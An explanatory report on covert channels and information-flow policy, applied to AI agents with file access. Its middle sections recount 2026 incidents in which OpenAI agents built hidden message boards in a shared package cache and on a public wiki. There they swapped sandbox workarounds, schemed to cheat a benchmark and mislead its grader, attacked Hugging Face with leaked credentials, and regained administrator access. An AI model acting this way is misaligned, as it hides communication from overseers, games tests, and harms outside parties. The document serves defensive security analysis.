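# Covert channels and data leaks open to AI agents with ordinary file access

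## What a covert channel is and what file access gives an agent

A covert channel is a route that lets information pass between parties on a computer system in violation of the system's security policy. The idea dates from the early 1970s, when programs belonging to different people had begun to share machines. The US government later included a search for such channels in its evaluations of its most trusted systems. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, and many agents have tools that read, write and list files. With those tools alone, an agent may be able to pass information to another agent, to a later run of itself or to an outsider by a route that nobody built for communication.

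### Lampson's borrowed program

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a service, a program owned by someone else, on private data. The paper assumes that the system already keeps the service away from everything the customer has not granted it. The service can still harm the customer in two ways. It may do its job badly, leaving the customer with wrong outputs as evidence for a claim. Or it may pass the data to its owner, and the customer will generally see no sign of this. Confinement means preventing a program from passing information to anyone except its caller.

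Lampson listed seven ways for the service to leak data. A service with its own memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it. It can write a permanent file in the owner's directory. It can create a temporary file, which no reasonable system would forbid, and give the owner access. The owner checks periodically whether the file exists and reads it before the job ends and the file disappears. The service can also send a message through the system's facility for communication between processes (running programs). It can encode data in the bill for its work, since the owner must get a copy. A strict format for bills limits this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

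The next example bears most directly on files. Some systems have an interlock, a rule that stops one program from opening a file for writing while another has it open for reading. Suppose the service may read a file that the service's owner may write. The owner's program can open the file for writing only when the service does not have it open, so the service can signal yes or no by opening or closing the file, without changing its contents. Lampson showed that three such files, one for the data and two with which the parties signal that they are ready, can carry a stream of bits. Once someone has noticed the problem, it is easy to fix. When another program wants to write the file, the system gives the confined program a copy to go on reading, so the write reveals nothing about who was reading.

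In the last example, the service sends a message by varying its ratio of computing to reading and writing, and a program running at the same time receives it by monitoring the machine's performance. Other activity on the machine adds noise to the signal. As long as the service has some effect on performance, codes from information theory can still get the message through, though perhaps at a very low rate.

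Lampson sorted the leaks into three categories. Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, either immediately or later. All the examples except the bill and the system load are storage channels. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Lampson used "covert" only for channels that nobody intended for information transfer, such as the system load.

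To prevent leaks, a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. Banning it from calling any other program would then be enough, but this is impractical because the ban would have to cover the operating system too. Lampson therefore allowed calls to other confined programs and to a trusted supervisor, an operating system that the customer believes will not leak the data or help anyone else leak it. For the bill and the load, the customer must decide what goes into each channel, and the supervisor must enforce that choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. A customer who finds this too burdensome and can accept some leakage can instead limit the channel's capacity, its highest error-free rate in bits per second. These measures require a list of every channel the supervisor offers, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would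 find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

### The definition, and what every channel needs

Later writers used "covert" more broadly. By 1983 Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, was applying it to storage channels as well, with a footnote warning that Lampson had not. The US Defense Department also used the broader meaning in the "Orange Book", its criteria for evaluating secure computers. The Orange Book's *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a covert channel as any communication channel that a process can exploit to "transfer information in a manner that violates the system's security policy".

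*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US government's National Computer Security Center, collects five definitions of a covert channel. Four define it by what it is made of or what its designers intended. The fifth, from 1990, defines it by the system's mandatory policy, meaning the rules on information flow that the system enforces and that users and programs cannot change. Under this definition, a potential communication between two subjects in an operating system is covert if and only if the policy model that the system implements makes any communication between the corresponding subjects illegal. Whether a file lock is a covert channel therefore depends on the policy of the deployment.

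A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for its security policy to hold. It includes the operating system kernel and the privileged processes around it, and it does the job of Lampson's trusted supervisor. Gligor represents a covert channel as a variable inside this base, together with the operations that alter it and the operations that reveal it. Small design decisions in the base create or remove channels. Unix, for instance, refuses to delete a directory that isn't empty. On a system with secrecy levels, a low-level user may own a folder that contains a high-level directory. A high-level process adds or removes files in the high-level directory, and the low-level user learns one bit from whether an attempt to delete it succeeds. The older Multics system did not have this channel because it deleted directories along with their contents. Changing Unix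 to match would break programs that rely on the refusal. Gligor distinguishes channels like this one, which a different specification would remove, from fundamental channels, which exist under any specification as long as processes share hardware such as processors or memory.

Every channel needs a sender, a receiver, a resource that both can reach and a way to keep in step. Kemmerer put this as four tests for a storage channel:

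- Both processes have access to the same attribute of a shared resource.
- The sender can force that attribute to change.
- The receiver can detect the change.
- Some mechanism starts the exchange and keeps its events in order.

The word "attribute" matters because one process may be able to tell only whether a file is locked, while another sees only its size. The last test requires what Kemmerer called imagination and insight, because the mechanism may itself be a second, slower channel. Files often make this test easy to pass because a stored value stays the same until someone changes it, so a run that starts after another has finished needs no signal from it. Kemmerer also considered a channel a concern only if the two processes are in separate protection domains and are not allowed to communicate directly, which saves the analyst a good deal of work.

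### Side channels, steganography and open exfiltration

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen describes a covert channel in an experimental secure kernel at MITRE, a US research organisation. Millen had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a formal statement of military secrecy rules. At a meeting about the kernel, its designer explained that a high-level process could use up the disk quota and a lower-level process could detect this. The proof was sound, but access-control models of that kind did not cover such channels.

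Other kinds of leak are easy to confuse with a covert channel. A side channel reveals information that no sender intended to send. If a payroll program writes one line per employee to a protected file, anyone who can list the directory can estimate the number of employees from the file's size. Steganography hides a message inside content that looks ordinary, such as a picture whose pixels have been changed too slightly for a viewer to notice. It suits parties who are allowed to exchange content while a censor watches. Millen classes steganography as information hiding, the modern name for the misuse of what Lampson called legitimate channels.

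Exfiltration is moving data out of the place where it is allowed to be, whether or not the transfer is disguised. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns that without network isolation a compromised agent could send out a user's SSH keys, the files used to log in to other machines. Blocking network connections stops that theft, but it doesn't close a covert channel that uses the disk quota.

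### Storage and timing, noisy and noiseless

In a storage channel, one party changes a stored value and another reads it, directly or indirectly. The disk quota, the interlock and the undeletable directory all work this way. In a timing channel, one party changes how long something takes for another, and this can also be done with files. According to an account on Multicians, a history site for Multics, an engineer at Honeywell heard around 1976 that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later he demonstrated two processes that communicated at teletype speed. The sender either read or skipped certain pages of a public library file, and the receiver used the delays to work out which pages the sender had read, so neither had to write to the file.

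Gligor sees no fundamental theoretical difference between storage and timing channels and keeps the division only for consistency with the Orange Book. Timing channels also pass information through at least one stored variable, even if its value disappears once the receiver has sensed it. They differ in that the parties use a common clock, either to carry the data or to synchronize. Adding explicit stored variables for synchronization turns a timing channel into a storage channel, and replacing those variables with clock readings turns it back. Millen mentions one channel, based on the position of a disk's arm, that specialists never managed to classify as either type. The division still helps in practice because it gives the analyst specific things to look for. A timing channel needs a receiver with a time reference and a sender that can affect how long the receiver waits, and a review of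 stored values alone can miss both.

Channels can also be divided by reliability. A channel is noiseless if the receiver gets every symbol right with probability 1, whatever other users do. The directory channel is noiseless because the two parties can use private directories that nobody else touches. Channels through a shared processor are noisy because any third program that runs at the wrong moment can corrupt a bit. Error-correcting codes fix these errors but lower the transmission rate. Gligor calls that rate "bandwidth", while acknowledging that the term strictly applies to analog signals. Sender and receiver can also use several variables as a group, which spreads the synchronization overhead across them. Gligor calls such channels aggregated, and they are one reason why studying each channel separately can understate the total rate.

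### What an agent can reach in 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex, OpenAI's, show what ordinary file access now includes. Claude Code has file tools that read, edit and create files, and a shell that can run any command the user could. The shell also exposes metadata, which is what a file system records about a file besides its contents, such as its name, size, times and permissions. Claude Code can run a built-in set of read-only commands, including directory listing, without asking. In manual mode, it asks before its file tools go outside the folder where it started. That boundary is only a prompt, and a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

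A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system limits what an agent's commands can do. Claude Code ships with its sandbox off. According to Anthropic's documentation, once the user turns it on, shell commands can write to the working directory, a temporary directory for that user and any folders the user adds. By default, they have been able to read files anywhere on the computer except in certain denied directories. The agent's file tools run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead, so a sandbox rule against reading a file does not stop the Read tool. The trusted computing base therefore includes the Claude Code program as well as the kernel.

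Codex has tighter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, local commands by default have no network access and can write only in the workspace. But the workspace includes temporary directories such as /tmp, which other programs on the machine also use. The cloud version runs in isolated containers.

A cache can serve more than one machine. A package cache keeps downloaded software so that the next job doesn't have to download it again, and an organisation may run one for all its agents. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reports that in July 2026 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another used an internal package repository as a message board.

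Lampson's first condition was that a confined program keep no memory, but agent products now offer memory as a feature. In local use, Claude Code by default writes notes for its later sessions. Each code repository has one memory directory, shared by all its worktrees, which are separate working copies that let several agents work side by side. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of the index file, whichever comes first, at the start of every conversation. For agents that Anthropic hosts, *Using agent memory* describes stores that appear as directories inside the sandbox. Agents can read and write to these stores unless the developer chooses otherwise, and the stores stay in sync across every session that shares them. Each change leaves a version that nobody can edit, attributed to the session that made it, although Anthropic may delete past versions after 30 days. Codex can also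 turn earlier conversations into local memory files if the user enables the feature, and OpenAI's *Memories* says that Codex redacts secrets from these files.

Logs provide an audit trail, which lets someone check afterwards how a system was used, but they are also files that can hold sensitive data. Claude Code writes whatever passes through a tool into a plaintext transcript, so if it reads a file containing a password, the transcript will contain the password too. Anthropic states that operating-system file permissions are the transcript's only protection.

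The table shows who else can normally see each of these places if nobody has restricted access. The entries on memory and transcripts are based on Anthropic's documentation, and the others on how shared file systems and caches ordinarily work.

| Place | Other programs under the same account | Later runs of the agent | Other accounts or machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working directory | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone pushes the files to a shared repository |
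| Temporary directory | Yes | Until a cleanup or restart | Other accounts can often see names in /tmp |
| Shared package cache | Yes | Until the cache drops the item | Every job that the cache serves |
| Claude Code memory | Yes | Yes, with the index loaded automatically | No, the files stay on one machine |
| Hosted memory store | Only sessions that attach the store | Yes, if they attach it | Those with access to the workspace's API or console |
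| Claude Code transcripts | Yes | For 30 days by default | No, unless something copies them |

Most of these places are files, which Kemmerer called overt channels. Everyone recognises files as containers for data, and ordinary access control can govern them. A note in a shared directory still counts as a covert channel under the Orange Book's definition if the policy forbids communication between the agent that left it and the agent that reads it. If there is no such policy, and the agents run under one account and are restricted only by that account's file permissions, then by Gligor's analysis it makes little sense to ask what a program might leak through a lock or a quota. Permissions that a user can set at will cannot stop a program acting for that user from releasing the same data through ordinary files.

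## Cases in which agents used shared storage to communicate

In 2026, OpenAI's agents left one another messages in places where the company had not intended them to communicate. Two cases are well documented, one involving a store of software packages inside OpenAI and the other a public wiki. Both count as covert channels under the Orange Book's definition, even though anyone who listed the right directory or opened the right page could read most of the messages.

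### The package repository at OpenAI

OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog, so that agents in sandboxes could install software without contacting the internet directly. Artifactory fetched packages and cached them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI meant its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but they shared the repository.

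The messages began well before the incident that made them public. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note asking for an upload, although it thought a reply was unlikely. From the next day, other agents that were probing Artifactory found notes like this and added their own. The shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages also let them write files, so they did not need to exploit a security flaw.

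An internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. Over the next two days, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new jobs and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. The rebuild wiped the board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance.

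Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board within about a day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board. OpenAI chose the period they could examine.

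OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Stuck agents began to explore the Artifactory package cache, where they could see the paths of packages that other agents were fetching. At that point the cache was a side channel, since the other agents were only installing software. It became a storage channel after one agent discovered it could create directories there. About seven hours later, having concluded that its task was impossible, this agent created a directory whose name was a request for ideas. Other agents saw the name when they listed the cache, and they replied with directories of their own. The agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to do this.

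The new board used names, which agents could still set without logging in, whereas the earlier board had mainly used the contents of files. In Kemmerer's terms, OpenAI had dealt with one attribute of the shared resource and left another open. The two accounts differ on when the new board began. OpenAI records the first write at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put the first message at about 23:00. OpenAI was probably counting from the agent's first test directories, and Wijk and colleagues from its request for help seven hours later.

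### What the agents sent, and why

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. One newcomer described the cache in its reasoning as a "covert mailbox among agents". By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues found that, from 7 to 13 July, agents used about 37,000 messages to share information or ideas, 19,000 to ask questions or make requests, and 6,700 to report results. The agents also sent nearly 6,000 files, each split across hundreds or thousands of directory names. These fragments made up most of the board's 1.2 million entries.

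OpenAI estimates that this part of the cache carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory in that period. Agents also used another part of the cache, the descriptive properties attached to stored items, and made-up page names that Artifactory cached when an agent requested them. Some agents shared files through outside services.

As the board grew, its users ran into the usual problems of shared storage. By the evening of 9 July, a listing of the top level had reached 14 MB. Two agents, apparently independently, thought of a mailbox, a directory where others could leave replies. Nothing on the board proved who had written a message. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys and together signed 429 messages.

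Much of the shared information was about how to cheat. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within an hour of the first message, an agent had posted a way to calculate the flags from public information. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to mislead it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

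Their search for information about the grader led them to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that users had exposed online, and it posted them to the board. The next day, after agents posted a working way to extract data, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by that afternoon, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. About 700 agents eventually took part. Some agents that found the board judged the work unethical and left.

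Many of the runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the next day the company disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to training. It trains models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that they continued to collaborate in settings where the tool was off. It reviewed one training run that contributed to the internal research model behind most of the July activity. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. In the July tests, agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The explanation is plausible,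 but it rests on OpenAI's analysis of its own models, and the outside investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

### Notes for later runs

An agent's note can start a communication channel even if it wasn't written for another agent. OpenAI found that agents in training often wrote notes into shared infrastructure as external memory or to test a system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that other agents were present, and began using the same location to collaborate.

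The July board also let one agent hand its work to another. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, and asked for the founder's full notes. The founder posted a compressed file of its findings, in pieces. In its reasoning, the new agent called the founder its predecessor. It skipped an inspection of some source code because the notes listed that as done, and it went on to coordinate hundreds of agents.

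Messages could also stay on the board after an agent had lost its record of writing them. This happened because the agents' containers sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and removed recent activity from its transcript. Other agents left scripts that would report on the grading process after their own runs had ended. These agents could not benefit from the reports, and some described the scripts in their reasoning as help for their peers.

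Stored material also passed between different models. On 19 July, agents running another internal OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. They used these to regain administrator access to Artifactory.

Nobody set up these runs to tempt agents into leaving notes, or to test whether they would. But the conditions were unusual. Many tasks were impossible, which gave agents more reason to look for help. Some agents had enough budget to work for days, and OpenAI had left off safeguards that it uses in its products. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's production software and system prompt could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That evaluation measured attacks on infrastructure, so it gives little indication of how often a deployed agent would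 leave a note using permissions it already has.

### The public wiki

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors, appeared on 4 September 2026. It documents about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites. Most were on DSE wiki, a German-language programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous ten years. The wiki kept the text of most edits, so the four researchers could reconstruct many pages that a moderator had deleted. They could not see the agents' reasoning.

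The posts show that the agents had to look up facts on the web, usually in five rounds. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, and then only 65 seconds to answer the next one. With so little time, an answer that another agent had already posted was valuable. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the activity as probably part of a test of hacking ability, but the questions on the wiki do not support that.

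The agents were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it. They found that one wiki accepted edits through the type of request that normally only fetches a page. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, points out that using these requests only for reading is a convention that websites do not have to follow. A sandbox that allows only these requests therefore prevents writing only if every site it can reach follows the convention.

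The agents first managed to edit the wiki on 24 May and began by posting lists of useful links. Activity jumped on 16 June, and they started to address one another directly. They asked for answers, pooled results and exchanged ways around the sandbox's restrictions. On 19 June, an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page with a name near the end of the alphabet. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from some on 1 and 2 July.

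At first, only circumstantial evidence linked the agents to OpenAI. They posted under 3,700 different names of their own choosing, according to Ars Technica. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* adds that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI and many other companies use.

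According to the wiki's visitor records, internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited on 21 June, the day before the edits stopped, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. The four researchers concluded that the agents belonged to OpenAI, and that the company had discovered the board and probably intervened.

OpenAI confirmed the first of these conclusions on 5 September. Its statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints in full, described an incident "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) also reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. In the statement, OpenAI did not attribute individual posts or, as Nolan notes, say when it had learned of the activity. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had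 known for weeks. The timing of the visits fits an intervention by OpenAI, but the company did not confirm one in its statement.

The link between the wiki and the package repository is less clear. collusion.wiki treats the two groups of agents as probably separate. Mowshowitz thinks the wiki explains why messages on the July board began with "zz", a prefix that put them at the top of a listing in reverse alphabetical order. Wijk and colleagues, writing before the wiki case became public, suggested that the board's founder might have copied the prefix from a repository name it happened to see. No direct evidence supports either explanation.

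### Shared places that nobody had listed as channels

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers kept finding more such sites after the wiki report. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made nearly 30 edits to a schoolteacher's chemistry wiki and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. One researcher linked the agents to tens of thousands of requests for a single news page at Vanderbilt University. The requests contained one user's access key and the agents' queries for crime data, and the university's public statistics page displayed them. Fortune does not report that any other agent read them there, so this may have been a leak rather than communication.

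Some cases probably remain unknown. OpenAI's August reports did not mention the wiki, which became public only because outside researchers went looking. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

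In all these places, agents had access so they could fetch something, and that access also let them change something others could see.

| Place | Intended use | What the agents changed | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifactory before the July rebuild | Fetching packages | Files and the properties of stored items | Agents using the same repository |
| Artifactory from 8 July | Fetching packages | Names of directories in the cache | Agents using the rebuilt repository |
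| DSE wiki | Reading web pages | The text of wiki pages | Anyone |
| Vanderbilt's statistics page | Reading web pages | Entries in a log of requests | Anyone |

The agents used little steganography. They wrote most messages in clipped but readable English, and most of the files on the July board were in common compressed formats. Wijk and colleagues decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified. Someone who knew where to look could have followed much of the traffic, and OpenAI's responders recognised a message board in June.

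Nobody had treated these shared places as possible channels. OpenAI says its network controls were meant to address uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. It does not list messages between agents through a service they had permission to use. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, JFrog had not designed Artifactory to keep its users from communicating. Giving each agent its own cache would have removed this particular channel.

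Stored messages made Kemmerer's fourth test easy to pass. The agents did not need to agree on a location in advance, because many ran the same model on similar tasks, got stuck in similar ways and searched the same places. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents immediately understand very terse messages, and suggest that this shared background may be why. It also helped researchers, who according to Mowshowitz found some of the message boards partly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved in the July incident, where it would look for one if it went rogue.

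## Stating which flows of information are forbidden

An analyst who searches a deployment like OpenAI's for covert channels will find shared names, sizes and locks everywhere. Which of these matter depends on who is forbidden to inform whom, so the analyst has to write down those prohibitions first. The computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer followed the same order in their 1982 paper on security policies. According to *Noninterference*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on the paper, they started from a community's needs and turned them into a formal requirement. They then modeled the system and checked it against the requirement.

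### Policies that users can and cannot change

A discretionary policy, such as ordinary file permissions, lets users decide who may see their files, while a mandatory policy binds both users and their programs. Gligor considers covert channels relevant only to mandatory policies because of Trojan horses, programs that secretly do something their user did not ask for. Proctor and Neumann (1992) point out in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* that when only discretionary permissions protect the data, it is easier for a Trojan horse to copy the data to a place the attacker may read than to signal it covertly. Discretionary permissions still protect users from one another when nobody is running hostile software.

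A rule is mandatory for an agent only if the agent cannot change it. An agent that runs under its user's account can usually change the permissions on that user's files. A network block imposed from outside the sandbox is mandatory if the agent cannot edit the settings that control it. Approval prompts are harder to classify, since the agent cannot waive them but the user can. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a shell that tracks the data an agent uses, cites Anthropic's figure that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. When users allow that many exceptions, an analyst can hardly use the rule to decide which channels violate it.

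### Secrecy, integrity and separation

The Bell-LaPadula model protects secrecy by giving every file and program a level. A program may read only files at or below its own level and write only to files at or above it. Gligor gives the example of confidential personnel files and an unclassified telephone directory. A program at the confidential level can read both but cannot write to the directory, so it cannot copy personnel data into it. Any hidden way of passing that data to the unclassified level is a covert channel.

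Levels need not be ranked in a single order. Kim and colleagues also use labels that list the people who may read a document. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary based on both.

The disk quota at MITRE exposed a gap in this model. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) explains that the model controls flows only through the objects named in it. Those objects do not include the system's own access tables, so two of the rules that Bell and LaPadula proposed for changing access let information leak.

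Biba's model protects integrity, the trustworthiness of data, by stopping less trusted data from influencing more trusted programs and files. Gligor describes an accounts payable program that prints cheques on a trusted user's instructions. If the program contains a Trojan horse, a less trusted user could send it instructions through a covert channel and make it print improper cheques. No secret leaves the system, so an analyst looking only for leaks would miss this channel.

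Separation forbids flows in both directions. *Proof of Separability* (Rushby, 1982) requires that each user of a shared machine see exactly what a private machine would have shown. Suppose two agents work for competing clients and keep their files in separate folders on one disk. Even if neither can open the other's files, one can fill the disk and make the other's next save fail. A private disk would still have had room, so the policy forbids this flow too.

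The same flow can be legal under one policy and illegal under another. Gligor compares a separation policy with a multilevel policy, which lets information move from lower to higher secrecy levels. If a program at the public level can lock a file and a program at the confidential level can notice the lock, the first can signal to the second. This is a covert channel under the separation policy, but under the multilevel policy it is an awkward way of sending a message that the public program may send anyway. A signal from the confidential program to the public one breaks both policies. Choosing the multilevel policy can therefore shorten the list of covert channels without any change to the machine, but some channels will remain under any mandatory policy.

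### The pairs that matter for agents

An agent deployment has four main pairs of sender and receiver, and one policy rarely suits all of them.

| Sender and receiver | Policy that fits | A flow it forbids | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to parallel agent | Separation | Messages in the directory names of a shared cache | Pooling results and reusing downloads |
| Agent to its later run | Separation between clients, Biba within one client's work | Notes on one client's files reaching a job for another | Carrying lessons between clients, or acting on stored outside data |
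| Agent to outsider | Bell-LaPadula | A public post based on a confidential file | Web searches that draw on internal documents |
| Outsider to agent | Biba | Text in a downloaded paper deciding which software the agent installs | Paying an invoice that arrived by email |

Separating parallel agents hinders their work little when each has a complete task of its own, as in most tests, but much more when they are building one program together. Proctor and Neumann describe an extreme form of separation, in which each secrecy level has its own hardware with no connection to the rest. Such a system has no covert channels, but people must carry data between its parts by hand. If their procedures become complicated, accidental leaks could become frequent.

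Agents that have to cooperate can do so through a reviewer. Rushby describes a similar arrangement in an encryption device, where messages may pass from the private side to the network side only through the encryption unit or a bypass for addresses. This policy is intransitive because the private side may send information to the encryption unit, and the unit may send information to the network side, but the private side may not send information directly to the network side. A code review between two agents could follow the same pattern. The policy requires only that everything pass through the reviewer, so someone must separately specify what the reviewer should stop.

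For later runs, the strictest policy is Lampson's ban on memory, which would also stop an agent from resuming its own work. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) shows why a weaker policy still has to cover stored data. In its example, an agent saves the details of an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay. If an attacker chose the account number, the money goes to the attacker even though the agent takes the steps the user wanted. Biba's policy would block the payment because it depends on untrusted data. When Girrens and Wang enforced both secrecy and integrity on tasks that spanned several requests, the share of tasks completed fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. One way to complete more of these tasks is to let a person vouch for particular items. In *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agent memory, the agent gets only an opaque reference to untrusted content until someone endorses it.

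A policy that keeps data secret from outsiders has to follow the data through every copy and rewording. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) traces this idea to the early mandatory access control models and notes that it would stop an agent from removing a confidential document's restrictions by passing it through a summarization tool. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find related work on the web and compare it with a confidential design. A strict sandbox blocks the task, while one lax enough to allow it also lets a malicious instruction in a downloaded paper make the agent send the design to an attacker. Under Bell-LaPadula, the agent could download the papers first and read the design afterwards. From then on it could not contact a public site, because even the address of a page it requested could contain part of the design.

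The malicious paper is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read. Biba's policy is the natural defence, but it also blocks a lot of legitimate work. On tasks with a single request, the completion rate fell from 53.0% to 29.0% when Girrens and Wang enforced both policies. The integrity checks were the main cause, because many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside information.

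Kim and colleagues describe a looser rule, which requires an action to satisfy only one of the two policies. Data may then reach someone who is not entitled to it, as long as no untrusted input influenced the decision to send it. This rule would stop an injected instruction from leaking data, but it would not stop an agent that had read only trusted files and decided by itself to send their contents. OpenAI's agents started their message boards without an outsider's prompting, so a rule against such messages has to apply whatever led the agent to write them.

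### What "no flow" means precisely

Goguen and Meseguer called their definition noninterference. In Gligor's notation, *w* is any sequence of inputs to the system that ends with an input from Y, and *Y(w)* is the output Y gets in reply to that last input. *w/X* is the same sequence with all of X's inputs deleted. X is noninterfering with Y if, for every such sequence,

*Y(w) = Y(w/X)*

The Unix directory that the system refuses to delete makes a short example. Let X be a program at a high secrecy level and Y one at a low level, and let *w* consist of three steps:

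1. Y creates a directory and assigns it to the high level.
2. X creates a file in the directory.
3. Y asks the system to delete the directory.

Y gets an error because the directory is not empty. Without step 2, the same request succeeds. The outputs differ, so X interferes with Y, although Y never opened the file and X wrote only at its own level. On Multics, which deletes a directory along with its contents, the request succeeds in both cases and this sequence reveals nothing. But to establish noninterference, an analyst must show that the outputs match for every possible sequence, including long ones, because a system might reveal X's action to Y only after a delay.

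This definition can express all three policies. Separation forbids either party from interfering with the other. Bell-LaPadula forbids a program from interfering with any program whose level is lower than its own or not comparable to it. Biba forbids less trusted programs from interfering with more trusted ones.

The equation removes X's actions but not data already on the disk. If Y can read a secret file that existed at the start, Y gets the same contents with or without X's inputs, so the equation still holds. Agents often start work among existing files, so their policy also needs a rule about stored contents. Language models' outputs also vary by chance. A version called probabilistic noninterference compares the probabilities of outputs instead, but it is very hard to establish for an agent. *PACE* (2026), which describes a defence that checks an agent's tool calls, calls it "the yardstick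 we measure against, not a property we claim".

### From single steps to a proof

In 1984, Goguen and Meseguer proved the unwinding theorem, which makes it possible to verify noninterference by checking single steps instead of an endless set of input sequences. Two states are Y-equivalent if Y cannot tell them apart, either now or after any further inputs. The theorem states that X is noninterfering with Y if and only if every input from X takes every state to a state that is Y-equivalent to it.

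To use the theorem, an analyst lists the stored values that Y can observe, which make up Y's view. In Rushby's version, the analyst then proves three conditions:

- Y's outputs depend only on Y's view.
- If two states look the same to Y, they still look the same after any single action.
- An action by X does not change Y's view.

If all three conditions hold for one step, a proof by induction extends them to sequences of any length. In the directory example, Y's output depends on whether the directory is empty, so that fact must be part of Y's view. X can change it by creating a file, which breaks the last condition. Leaving the fact out of Y's view would break the first condition. Either way, the analyst can trace the failed proof to the stored value behind the channel. Analysts can also look for these values with less mathematics by using a shared resource matrix, a table of operations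 and the attributes they read or change.

The conditions must hold for every operation and every value that Y could observe, which is why full proofs have covered only small systems. In 1993, Gligor thought that proving them by hand might be impractical for a trusted computing base of significant size, and no automated tools could handle one. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. seL4 is a microkernel, a minimal operating system core, and has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

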